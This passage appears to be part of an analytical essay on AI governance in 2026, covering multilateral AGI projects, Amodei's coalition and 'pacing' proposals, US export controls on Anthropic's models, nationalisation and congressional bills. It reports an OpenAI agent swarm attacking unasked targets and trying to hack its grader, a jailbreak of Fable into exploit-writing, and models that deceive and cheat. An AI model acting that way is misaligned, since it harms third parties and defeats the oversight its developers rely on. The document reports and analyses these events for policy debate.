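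The computers abroad may be a better deterrent. If the United States broke away, six of the other eight founders could decrypt the model and run it on the remaining half of the chips. The United States would then have an equally equipped rival instead of a monopoly. This might keep it in the project, but if it left anyway, the former allies would be in a race.

These safeguards work best before anyone has overwhelming power. A government that already controlled a much stronger superintelligence might be able to disable the kill switches or seize the foreign data centres before its partners could react. The other countries could also never enforce the treaty against the United States, because enforcement counts as a major decision and together they would have at most 48% of the votes. Hobbes rejected conditions on a sovereign for much the same reason, that no one could enforce them.

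Rob Wiblin, who hosted the same interview, said that an open, pluralistic system under a dominant power would exist "purely at their pleasure". MacAskill's plan to renegotiate has this weakness. The members would have to agree on permanent arrangements within five years of AGI, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If AI had improved as quickly as he and Hadshar fear, the other countries would have little to bargain with by then.

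The AI's own values are the restraint most likely to survive. The draft allows the members to require that the AI not be loyal to any one country or person. MacAskill told Wiblin that every member would want the AI to refuse to help an American president seize power, for example. If this worked, a would-be dictator would control the data centres but have no AI willing to help. But it requires reliable alignment and a way to prevent anyone from retraining the model in secret. This restraint would also do little to protect the rest of the world if the members agreed to change the rules.

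Making those rules impossible to change would create another problem. A commenter on *Thoughts on AGI and world government* argued that an AI has itself taken over if it rejects anything that would end human rule. On this view, people would remain in charge only if the AGI gave governments the means to prevent another AGI and then deleted itself. This conclusion is extreme, but an AI that no government could overrule would be close to the machine singleton Bostrom described.

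The design therefore addresses the abuse premise fairly well while power is still divided, because it makes it harder for one government to take all of it. But it offers no good way to deal with a government that has already done so.

### China, secrecy and competing projects

China would have little influence under this plan. Even if it bought the entire 23%, the founders would have 67% between them and could outvote it on every major decision. China would also have no kill switch and no part of the weights. MacAskill left China out of the founding group because he assumed the United States would refuse to include it.

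People who want China included can argue that excluding it leaves the most dangerous race in place. Forethought itself notes that including China could reduce racing and the risk of war. China might see a Western project with a monopoly, much larger training runs and control of the chip supply as an attempt to dominate it, and a promise to respect its sovereignty would be hard to believe for the reasons above. The American lead might also be too short for the project to pause. However, including China would make it harder to keep the technology secret and to reach an agreement quickly.

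Secrecy is difficult even among allies. A reader of *Intelsat as a model for international AGI governance* thought that stopping the technology from spreading beyond a multilateral project would be hard, perhaps impossible, and that this alone might be a decisive objection. Giving only the founding countries full access would help, but spies could still target nine countries.

Kokotajlo's slowdown and the halt that Scher and colleagues drafted would both include China from the start. In an 80,000 Hours interview, Kokotajlo said he also wanted to keep the process reversible, which is difficult once one project has superintelligence.

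Other critics would rather keep several projects. Davidson and Hadshar had tentatively opposed merging Western labs because it would concentrate power, and the same objection applies here. MacAskill and Hadshar concede that governments face fewer checks than companies do. The commenter damc4 added that democracies have never been tested when elected officials could seize so much power so quickly, and suggested training AI across many small computers owned by many people. That would make a coup harder, but under the offence premise it would also give dangerous AI to more people who might misuse it.

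MacAskill told Wiblin that there was a "huge tension" between the project and his own support for spreading power widely. He has become more hesitant about the proposal since writing it. He now thinks it more likely that AI self-improvement will be fairly modest, and that companies will solve alignment because it is in their commercial interest.

If he is right, several competing companies may be safe enough, and the project would create a monopoly for little benefit. If AI improves extremely fast, the case for a single careful project is much stronger, but its members would have the least time to use their safeguards. The design is most useful between these cases, where AI improves fast enough to make competition dangerous but slowly enough for other governments to react. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that his colleagues' best guess was about five years of progress in one year, with perhaps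 a 10 or 20% chance of a much larger leap.

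## 2026: The democratic coalition restated, and the call to slow down

In 2024 Amodei proposed a coalition, which he called an entente, whose members would each keep control of their own AI, so it needs no voting shares or kill switches. He wanted the coalition to gain a decisive lead and then offer terms to everybody else. He and his company returned to the idea in five texts in 2026, and in all five they favoured a lead over China. But by September Amodei had decided that American companies were improving AI too fast to keep it safe and ought to slow down.

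### January: democracies and AI companies as threats

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January, Amodei describes powerful AI as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". He asks what a national security adviser should worry about if 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, appeared somewhere in about 2027. One worry is that the AI's owner would use it to seize power. Amodei fears this most from the Chinese Communist Party, followed by democracies that are competitive in AI, undemocratic states that host large data centres, and finally AI companies.

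The warnings about democracies and companies are an important addition, because the 2024 argument relied on democracies to use their lead well. Amodei now writes that because AI tools need so few operators, an elected government could get around the safeguards against turning its army and spies on its own people. He compares an AI-armed democracy to an immune system, which protects the body but can also attack it. He would completely rule out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda. He would allow fully autonomous weapons, since democracies may need them for defence, but he fears having too few "fingers on the button" and suggests oversight from outside the executive branch. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon that year was about limits of this kind.

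He also explains why he would not rely on a balance of power. Like Aschenbrenner, he doubts that nuclear weapons would deter a country with powerful AI, and he adds that such a country might take over its neighbours through propaganda without giving them a clear moment to retaliate. Drones and computer security can protect a country only if its AI is about as good as the attacker's, and he still thinks a temporary lead could become permanent. Even if several powers stayed evenly matched, each could repress its own population for ever, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

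The last point partly answers *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination*, which objects that a state's treatment of its own people does not show that it will attack others. Amodei agrees that the Chinese people are the most likely victims of their government's AI, and he can say that permanent repression is terrible even if it never spreads abroad. But a military lead mainly protects the countries that have it. To help people inside China, he suggests an international taboo against the worst abuses, and he wants democracies' intelligence services to weaken autocracies from within. An autocrat who reads this has another reason not to trust an agreement with the coalition. In any case, Amodei said in January that he was sceptical of most international cooperation on AI, except possibly on biological weapons, because dictators do not want bioterrorism either.

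### May: a lead built on chips

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) describes two possible worlds. In one, the United States tightens its export controls and American models are 12 to 24 months ahead by 2028. In the other, Chinese labs are only a few months behind, Chinese companies sell cheap and adequate AI around the world, and the Chinese government puts AI to use faster than its rivals.

The case for the first scenario rests on computing power. Anthropic cites an analysis finding that Huawei would produce 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Another study estimates that with stronger controls, America would have about 11 times as much computing power as China's AI sector. If chips decide who leads, American models should be far ahead, yet Anthropic put their lead at "at least several months". It attributes the narrow lead to smuggled chips, Chinese companies' use of data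 centres abroad, and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. It accuses Chinese labs of collecting those answers through thousands of fraudulent accounts.

This explanation is plausible, and a new US rule may soon test part of it. On 19 November the United States began to require licences for advanced chips in foreign data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (Business Times, 2026) reports that the Chinese lab Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses this access entirely. If Chinese labs remain about three months behind despite the rule, chips probably matter less than Anthropic thinks.

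Anthropic repeats Amodei's earlier argument that a close contest is bad for safety. It reports that only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety evaluations by the previous year. When prompted with a common jailbreaking technique, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. These figures are a good reason to worry about Chinese models, but a longer American lead would not make those models more likely to refuse such requests.

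According to the paper, talks with China about safety are most likely to succeed when the United States is far ahead. The two countries do not slow down together in either scenario, though only four months later Amodei proposed that they try.

### June: a coalition of sovereign states

In June, Amodei set out the coalition in more detail in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He expects AI to become the main source of military and economic power, and compares a country three years behind to medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. Members would share chips and chipmaking equipment freely and deny them to adversaries. They would also coordinate their safety rules and defend one another with AI-powered drones and cyberdefences. The coalition would start with democracies and gradually admit others that met its standards, ideally until every country had joined.

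Each country would keep "full authority over its own affairs", except that members would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards against it. The limits Amodei had urged on democracies in January became conditions of membership. For the United States, he suggests giving a court or legal panel an off switch for autonomous weapons and banning their use at home. He would also stop the government from buying personal data in bulk for analysis, and give anyone facing government action access to AI as capable as the government's.

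Nobody in this coalition is responsible for deciding whether a member has broken the conditions. The obvious punishment is to cut off the offending member's supply of chips. This would work on a small country that buys them from the others, but much less well on the United States, because its allies have some leverage over chips but depend on American military protection. Hobbes's objection to a covenant without the sword therefore applies most strongly to the member with the most power to abuse.

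The proposal is also harsh on outsiders, and The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* treats it as Cold War logic. The Toda Peace Institute's *The limits of a coalition of democracies* argues that if the risks are as large as Amodei thinks, governance must extend beyond the coalition. It proposes a United Nations process on verification and a body with wider legitimacy to certify the most dangerous systems and restrict them where necessary. This would give vulnerable countries a say, but it would not settle who could compel a great power to obey. Amodei's hope that the coalition will eventually include everyone does not help much in the meantime, since an engineered virus released in a non-member country would soon spread to members.

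Domestically, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft. He thought tougher measures might become necessary, perhaps relatively soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material. He was not ready to call for them on the existing evidence, but he changed his mind within three months.

### What changed over the summer

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons for the change. The first is that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mostly because AI was helping to build its own successors. Anthropic estimated in a September post that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. That estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, provided stronger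 evidence in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (2026). Using OpenAI's data, it calculated that the error in models' predictions of unseen text had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the previous four years.

The second reason was the attack on Hugging Face by a swarm of OpenAI's agents. By Amodei's account, the agents attacked targets that were unrelated to their task and that nobody had asked them to attack. Some sacrificed themselves so that the group could succeed. They also tried to hack the "grader", the system that scored their performance. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. But Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He added that similar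 but less severe incidents had happened at other companies, including Anthropic.

His forecast is a guess, and better computer security might make such an attack harder. The incident is strong evidence about the competence premise, because a leading American lab lost control of its own agents. A wider lead over China would not have prevented that, and a coalition that pooled its chips could have given the swarm more computers to run on.

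Amodei still thinks it made little sense to slow down in 2023, when people first called for a pause. He argues that researchers would have had nothing useful to do with the time, because learning about alignment from the models of that period was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models can deceive, cheat and carry out attacks, so he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a reasonable point about alignment research, but a weaker argument against using the time to negotiate treaties or build inspection systems, which take years and do not require a capable model.

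### September: three steps

"Pacing", as Amodei uses the word, does not mean halting training. Companies would take enough time to make each model safe, and outsiders would check that they had. He proposes three steps, which need not happen strictly in order:

- Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators the same sort of access as its employees. The evaluators check whether the lab keeps its safety commitments, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.
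- Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Some of this would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.
- Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step. In a reply quoted in *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026), Sam Altman agreed that the frontier needed pacing and promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too.

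Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, believes that Amodei is sincere but objects to letting the industry supervise itself. Amodei compares the evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf answers that bank supervisors are effective only because the government requires them and can impose severe fines. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, so evaluators who do similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's backers match its staff's pay, the evaluators are hardly independent. He thinks the result would resemble Arthur Andersen's relationship with Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited before both collapsed.

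This is a Hobbesian objection, though Karpf wants an ordinary regulator rather than a monopoly on AI. Amodei accepts part of it. In June he had called for governments to have the power to block models, and in September he asked them to make other companies accept evaluators. Karpf replies that Amodei supports only regulation that favours Anthropic, by making its rivals do what it already does. Amodei's later position on liability is some evidence against this, because he wants AI companies to remain liable for harm caused by their carelessness even when they have followed the new rules.

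In October METR, which Amodei had named as a possible evaluator, reviewed part of Anthropic's risk report and called it "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". It agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough. So an evaluator can publicly criticise a company it depends on for access. But METR had also seen examples, withheld from the public version, that made it think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Readers could not check this, and METR had no power to make Anthropic fix the problem.

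### Whether slowing down needs a dominant bloc

According to Bauschard's *The Race to What?* (2026), Amodei argued that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party, because those projects could otherwise pull ahead. A three-month lead would allow a three-month slowdown, far less than the year or two he wants. The rest must come from a longer lead or from China slowing down as well. Slowing down therefore does not require a dominant bloc if China agrees to it, but Amodei wants tighter export controls in case it does not.

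The limit may be too strict if Chinese labs depend on copying as much as Anthropic claims. Suppose, for example, that they are three months behind and half of their speed comes from copying American models. If American labs stopped for six months, the Chinese labs would catch up in the first three, because they could still copy the existing models. They would then have nothing better to copy, so they would continue at half speed and finish a month and a half ahead instead of three months. By the same reasoning, American labs could preserve some of their lead by keeping their best models private for longer.

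Bauschard agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he thinks Amodei never explains what a lead is. One country might have the best model while the other has better robots, more factories and more energy. AI-controlled drones still need someone to mine the minerals, build the parts and train the units that use them, so a slightly better model would not by itself let China dominate anyone. Like the critics of Aschenbrenner's national project, he warns that an overwhelming American lead could provoke China to act first, and he cites a 2025 FP Analytics report suggesting that China might move against Taiwan.

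Bauschard sees a contradiction in warning that AI might escape control but treating China's AI as an obedient weapon. This criticism is only partly fair, because in the passage he quotes, Amodei says that Chinese projects would run alignment risks and could dominate democracies militarily if they avoided those risks. It is odd, though, that Amodei describes American companies as "carefully preventing" these risks, since he wrote the essay partly because an American company had failed to prevent them.

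Other critics wanted less caution. Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, sided with President Trump, who wanted to win the race to superintelligence. Amodei answered this kind of objection in November. He argued, in the summary given by Mowshowitz (2026) in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, that the United States has other ways to slow China down and a large enough advantage to take reasonable precautions. This is a good defence of a delay of weeks, but for a delay of a year or more, Amodei would need either a much larger lead than the public models suggest or an agreement with China.

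### The talks with China

By autumn 2026 China was discussing AI safety with the United States, though Amodei had seen little sign of Chinese interest in early 2025. Trump and Xi agreed in September on a dialogue and an incident channel, and held further talks in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were necessary but gave no details, according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). China's account said the two countries should keep AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement.

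These talks are still weak evidence against the enforcement premise. Neither country has agreed to train a smaller model or to let in an inspector, so neither has yet had a chance to cheat on anything important. An incident channel can work without enforcement, because both governments benefit from knowing that an attack by runaway agents was an accident. A promise to keep humans involved in military decisions is harder to rely on, because a country might gain speed in battle by breaking it and its rival would struggle to find out.

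The talks count against the stronger claim that China will not discuss the subject. They are also relevant to Anthropic's view that such talks go best from a large lead, since the two governments began them when the best public Chinese models were only months behind. Anthropic could reply that the results were modest because the lead was so small. The United States restricted China's access to foreign data centres in the same month as the Shenzhen meeting. Amodei wants this combination of talks and chip controls, but Shultz (2026), in *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, accuses him of agitating for an AI cold war.

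### November: speed limits and Anthropic's delay

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) turns the September plan into proposals for American law. He wants required risk assessments, testing and audits; embedded evaluators; a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement (AI improving itself without people directing the work); and rules to pace the frontier. He still considers a complete stop infeasible and undesirable, because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and the world would lose AI's benefits. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely.

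He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller experiments would continue. The company paused general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse. On a trial basis, it would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

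Anthropic had previously argued against acting alone. Downes (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary that shares Amodei's title, reports the company's statement that a pause by one lab "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that was missing. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), the AI Futures Project, the research group behind *AI 2027*, gave a median forecast that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or roughly 5 to 7% of its length. The effect is probably so small because Anthropic's research continues, as does its competitors' work.

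A delay this short is more useful as an example than as extra time for safety work. Amodei defends it as part of a "race to the top", in which responsible practices help a company recruit and its rivals then copy them. He tells new employees to let the companies they turned down know which practice drew them to Anthropic, and says those companies soon take more interest in it. OpenAI's promise to accept evaluators fits this account, but accepting them is a much smaller sacrifice than falling months behind a competitor. In Hobbes's terms, Anthropic has performed first, but it has so far risked only a few weeks' delay.

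Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic is still racing to superintelligence to lead the race to the top, which encourages others to join both races. He considers Anthropic's idea of the top "woefully inadequate". Amodei admits that leading the field speeds it up, but he thinks a leader has more influence in moving others towards better practices. He also thinks Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

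On 18 November, twelve days before the delay, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety had called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" and accused it of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. According to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (2026), the signatories ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included Max Tegmark. The organisers also cited Anthropic's decision in February to drop its unilateral commitments to pause. That is the most damaging point, because a company that can drop one commitment under competitive pressure can drop others. Amodei says he hopes to formalise the new measures over time, but until he does, or a law requires them, Anthropic can abandon them at any time.

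A legal limit would also cover Anthropic's competitors. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a certain capability level. The group's long-term plan puts an international agreement before serious domestic regulation, but the group now thinks it may be good to start with domestic regulation. A six-week delay for every American lab would use about half of a three-month lead, so it would fit within Amodei's limit even if China agreed to nothing.

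## 2026: The United States government asserts control over frontier models

Before Amodei proposed legal speed limits in November, the US government had forced two of Anthropic's models off the market without any new law. At the time, the government and the company were in a separate dispute over whether an AI developer may restrict how the military uses its product.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

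Anthropic wanted assurances that the armed forces would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused any restrictions, and early in 2026 it designated the company a "supply-chain risk", a label for suppliers whose products could endanger military systems. OpenAI signed its own contract for classified work a day after the government acted against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

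Hobbes would probably have sided with the Pentagon. He held that only the sovereign commands the army, and a supplier that can forbid some uses of a weapon has a small veto over that command. But a company that sets terms for a sale isn't commanding anyone, and the government could have bought from another company. The designation went further than changing suppliers, because it treated the company itself as a threat.

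In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation of Anthropic, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). Every developer that trains and updates a model can influence it, so the same reasoning could apply to OpenAI or Google if either fell out with a president.

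### Mythos and Executive Order 14409

In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model so good at hacking that the company gave it only to selected partners for defensive work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a later version, Mythos 5, as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than every other model and all but the most skilled people.

Some officials and advisers were unimpressed at first. Hyperdimensional's *Leviathan Waking* recounts that David Sacks suggested Anthropic had raised too many false alarms, while Emil Michael, an under secretary at the Pentagon, argued that the whole field would soon have such models. This is the spread premise. If he was right, restricting one company could only delay the spread of these models.

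On 2 June, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of AI systems' hacking ability to decide which ones count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, but Trump put off signing it after the industry and Sacks objected, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished*.

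The order also says that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing. But this left officials free to use powers they already had under other laws, and another clause says that the order creates no rights that anyone can enforce against the government.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found further gaps. The order did not define a covered frontier model, and major developers could decline to take part. Federal systems holding sensitive details about models might also attract attackers. Three days later, a presidential memorandum told national security agencies to work with the industry to give their staff broad access to the most advanced models. Klare's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance* (2026) describes the two directives as a more "custodial" approach after a period in which companies had been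 fairly free to act as they chose.

### Eighteen days of export controls

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards and anyone could use it. Researchers at Amazon then found a way to prompt Fable into identifying software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. On 12 June, after learning of their report, the government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone.

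Anthropic says its later tests showed that several less capable models, including China's Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, the controls did almost nothing to limit attackers. But Anthropic was judging its own product, and officials may not have had those results when they acted. If the technique had unlocked everything Mythos could do, it would have been sensible to act first and check afterwards.

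On 26 June the government approved renewed access to Mythos for a set of US organisations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. Fable became available again the next day. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick confirmed the change and said the government had been working with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests.

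By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases, though it also interrupted harmless programming work more often. The company says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, considered both the old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong. The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* reports that the department dropped its licence requirement after Anthropic agreed to security commitments. The company promised to give the government early access to important models, although the June order had presented such access as voluntary. It also promised to lend staff to the government's testers and quickly report serious "jailbreaks", which are ways around a model's safeguards.

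OpenAI also limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June at the government's request, and got approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress concludes that the government now decides when companies may release their best models, without explicit authority from Congress. Officials reportedly finished the voluntary framework in early August but kept it secret. In September, ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the White House to publish it so that Congress could use it in writing a law. Secrecy is a serious defect in such rules because companies can't show that they meet a standard they don't know, and outsiders can't tell whether officials apply it equally.

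### Ball on the state as a tragic necessity

Dean Ball had been the main staff author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, according to Mounk's *Dean Ball on Who Should Control AI*. In *Before Leviathan Wakes*, published in his newsletter Hyperdimensional in May, he calls the state a "tragic necessity" that people must tolerate because they cannot imagine a civilisation that works without it. He doubts that AI itself will try to kill everyone and opposes almost all AI regulation, but he makes an exception for catastrophic misuse, such as a cyberattack on hospitals and power plants.

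His first reasons are how bad such disasters would be and the state's basic duty of defence. He also argues that the fear of being sued is too weak a deterrent. If someone used a model from a company worth $800 billion to do $5 trillion of damage, lawsuits could recover at most 16% of it from the company. Finally, he says security agencies will get involved whether or not people want them to, and he fears that they will then try to keep advanced AI for themselves. He considers a state monopoly the worst outcome, because it would be an unprecedented tool of tyranny and would deprive everyone else of AI's benefits. He concludes that people who distrust the state should define its role narrowly while they still can.

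The June controls soon confirmed part of this prediction. The government did intervene, but it did not take the models for itself.

Ball wrote *Leviathan Waking* while the controls were in force. He argues that "making superintelligence is a profoundly political act even in the healthiest of societies", and that a model like Mythos bears on the sovereignty of the state. Many people in Washington saw the release of Mythos as a move against the government. Ball thinks Anthropic was naive to rely on official statements that testing was voluntary, given its bad relations with the administration. A reader replied that Ball had not explained what the company should have done instead. The reader said Anthropic had already briefed the Pentagon and the NSA, and that officials might have turned against it even after a formal review.

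Ball wants Congress to pass a law that restrains both sides. He compares the June decision with drug regulation. The US drug regulator can reject a drug only for reasons set out in law. It must explain its decision in writing, and the company can appeal within the agency and then to the courts. Ball wants technical institutions for AI that prevent a model's fate from depending on its company's relationship with the White House, though he does not want a copy of the drug agency.

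### Regulatory markets

Ball draws on the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield for the design of those institutions. As Hyperdimensional explains her idea, elected governments should answer questions of value, such as how much catastrophic risk to tolerate, and private regulators should work out how to meet those goals. Public authorities would oversee the regulators, which would compete with one another so that their methods kept up with the technology.

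Ball uses Fable to show the difference between problems politicians can judge and problems that need technical expertise. Anthropic released the model with hidden limits that gave worse answers to people doing certain kinds of AI research. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that the company reversed this after researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Ball thinks nobody needs a technical audit to see that the hidden limits were unfair, so politicians can deal with them. Judging how dangerous a jailbreak is does take expertise, and he thinks the officials who did so in June had little time, little technical background and a prejudice against the company.

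In practice the two kinds of question are hard to separate. Anthropic has proposed scoring jailbreaks by how much they add to an attacker's abilities, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easy they are to use and how easy they are to discover. Experts could assign the scores, but deciding which score should lead a government to withdraw a model is a political choice.

Ball's own proposal differs from Hadfield's mainly in how companies join. Hadfield would require them to buy regulation from a licensed private body. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) would let them opt in, and would protect those that did from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If lawsuits barely deter catastrophes, as Ball later argued, the public would lose little protection against catastrophes under this plan. It might lose more protection against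 smaller harms, which a company can afford to pay for.

Competition among private regulators could also reward leniency. There are only a few frontier labs, so a regulator that lost one as a customer might lose much of its income. The government could revoke a lax regulator's licence, but it would need enough expertise of its own to notice the leniency. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, and argues that the proposal's most important requirements, including third-party audits, rely on prerequisites it doesn't state.

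Private regulators would not restrain a president who could ignore them and use export controls. Congress would also have to limit the president's use of those controls if it wanted to keep the country in the narrow corridor between a despotic state and a helpless one.

### The case for seizing the companies

The journalist Spencer Ackerman wants the government to take AI from its American owners, whereas Aschenbrenner had predicted that it would take charge of AGI to protect it from rivals abroad. *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (Ackerman 2026), published in October, calls AI a weapon of mass destruction in the hands of oligarchs. When Ackerman reposted the column in November as *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations*, he added that the owners should get nothing for their companies. He sees nationalization as a matter of sovereignty and suggests using the Defense Production Act.

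Ackerman combines two arguments with different premises, one about security and one about private wealth and power. On security, he cites Evan Hubinger, a senior researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%. He also cites a colleague who resigned because he thought the labs were gambling with people's lives. On wealth and power, Ackerman thinks a few untrustworthy men have inflated a financial bubble and are building a technology meant to eliminate office jobs.

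The security argument for public ownership of AI companies is separate from the objection to their owners' wealth and power. If every American owned an equal share of OpenAI, much of the objection to private wealth would disappear, but the company's models would be just as dangerous. The objection to the owners' power would remain even if AI turned out to be perfectly safe, though the security argument would then fail. The security argument is Hobbesian, but it supports public ownership only if the government would handle AI more safely than a regulated company would.

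Refusing to pay the owners serves only the second argument, since what shareholders receive has no effect on how a model behaves. It would also make a seizure harder to carry out, because the US Constitution requires fair payment when the government takes private property for public use. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorised it.

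Ackerman also attacks a draft bill from Anthropic, saying that under it AI could "kill or seriously injure" up to 50 people before regulators blocked a model. But a threshold for blocking a model in advance doesn't make smaller harms legal. The July text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), from Rep. Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk by almost the same threshold, more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. Hashim (2026), *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, makes a stronger objection, that the draft might make it legally harder than it already is to stop a dangerous release.

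Ball's fear of a state monopoly is an obvious objection to nationalisation, and the Pentagon dispute makes it more pressing. Ackerman worries that AI companies are embedding themselves in the security state, but nationalisation would give their models to the same state. In 2026, the models would have gone to an administration that refused to rule out using Claude for mass domestic surveillance. Ackerman would presumably reply that the public should control the models, but state ownership does not guarantee public control.

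The government has many options short of seizure, from ordinary safety rules to soft nationalization. In a September letter to the Senate, ARI (2026) and other groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent audits, without weakening stronger state laws. The Center for American Progress would give the president a temporary power to restrict models, subject to public disclosure, court review and possibly a congressional vote to overturn the decision. Taxes and competition law could address the owners' wealth and power more directly than control over releases would.

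Supporters of nationalisation can answer that rich companies will lobby to weaken any regulator, whereas a public owner does not have to bargain with them. That is an advantage, but nationalisation also removes a party that can sue the government when it goes too far.

### The White House Accord

The administration itself chose a much lighter approach. On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of checks:

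- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment, including whether it hacks into systems in ways its makers did not intend.
- An internal team checks that those controls work.
- An outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The Accord creates no new legal requirements. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Trump called the Accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. Amodei called it only a start, while Sacks treated it as evidence that the companies were accepting responsibility.

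On paper, the Accord is one of Hobbes's covenants without the sword, though the companies had some reason to fear breaking it because they had just seen the government pull a model from the market. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in December the White House's "SI Force" set a 31 December deadline for frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors. But the Accord did not say which failures would be penalized or limit the penalties, so companies could neglect their promises if officials lost interest, and officials could punish a company they disliked.

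### Three bills

Three proposals in Congress would write the government's power into law. The FRONTIER Act comes from Representative Lori Trahan, the MONITOR Act from Senator Adam Schiff, and the SAFE AI Act from Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy. None had become law by early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The table uses the comparison by Hashim and colleagues.

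| | FRONTIER | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Release | Government can block a dangerous model | Every advanced model needs approval | Commerce secretary can block a dangerous model |
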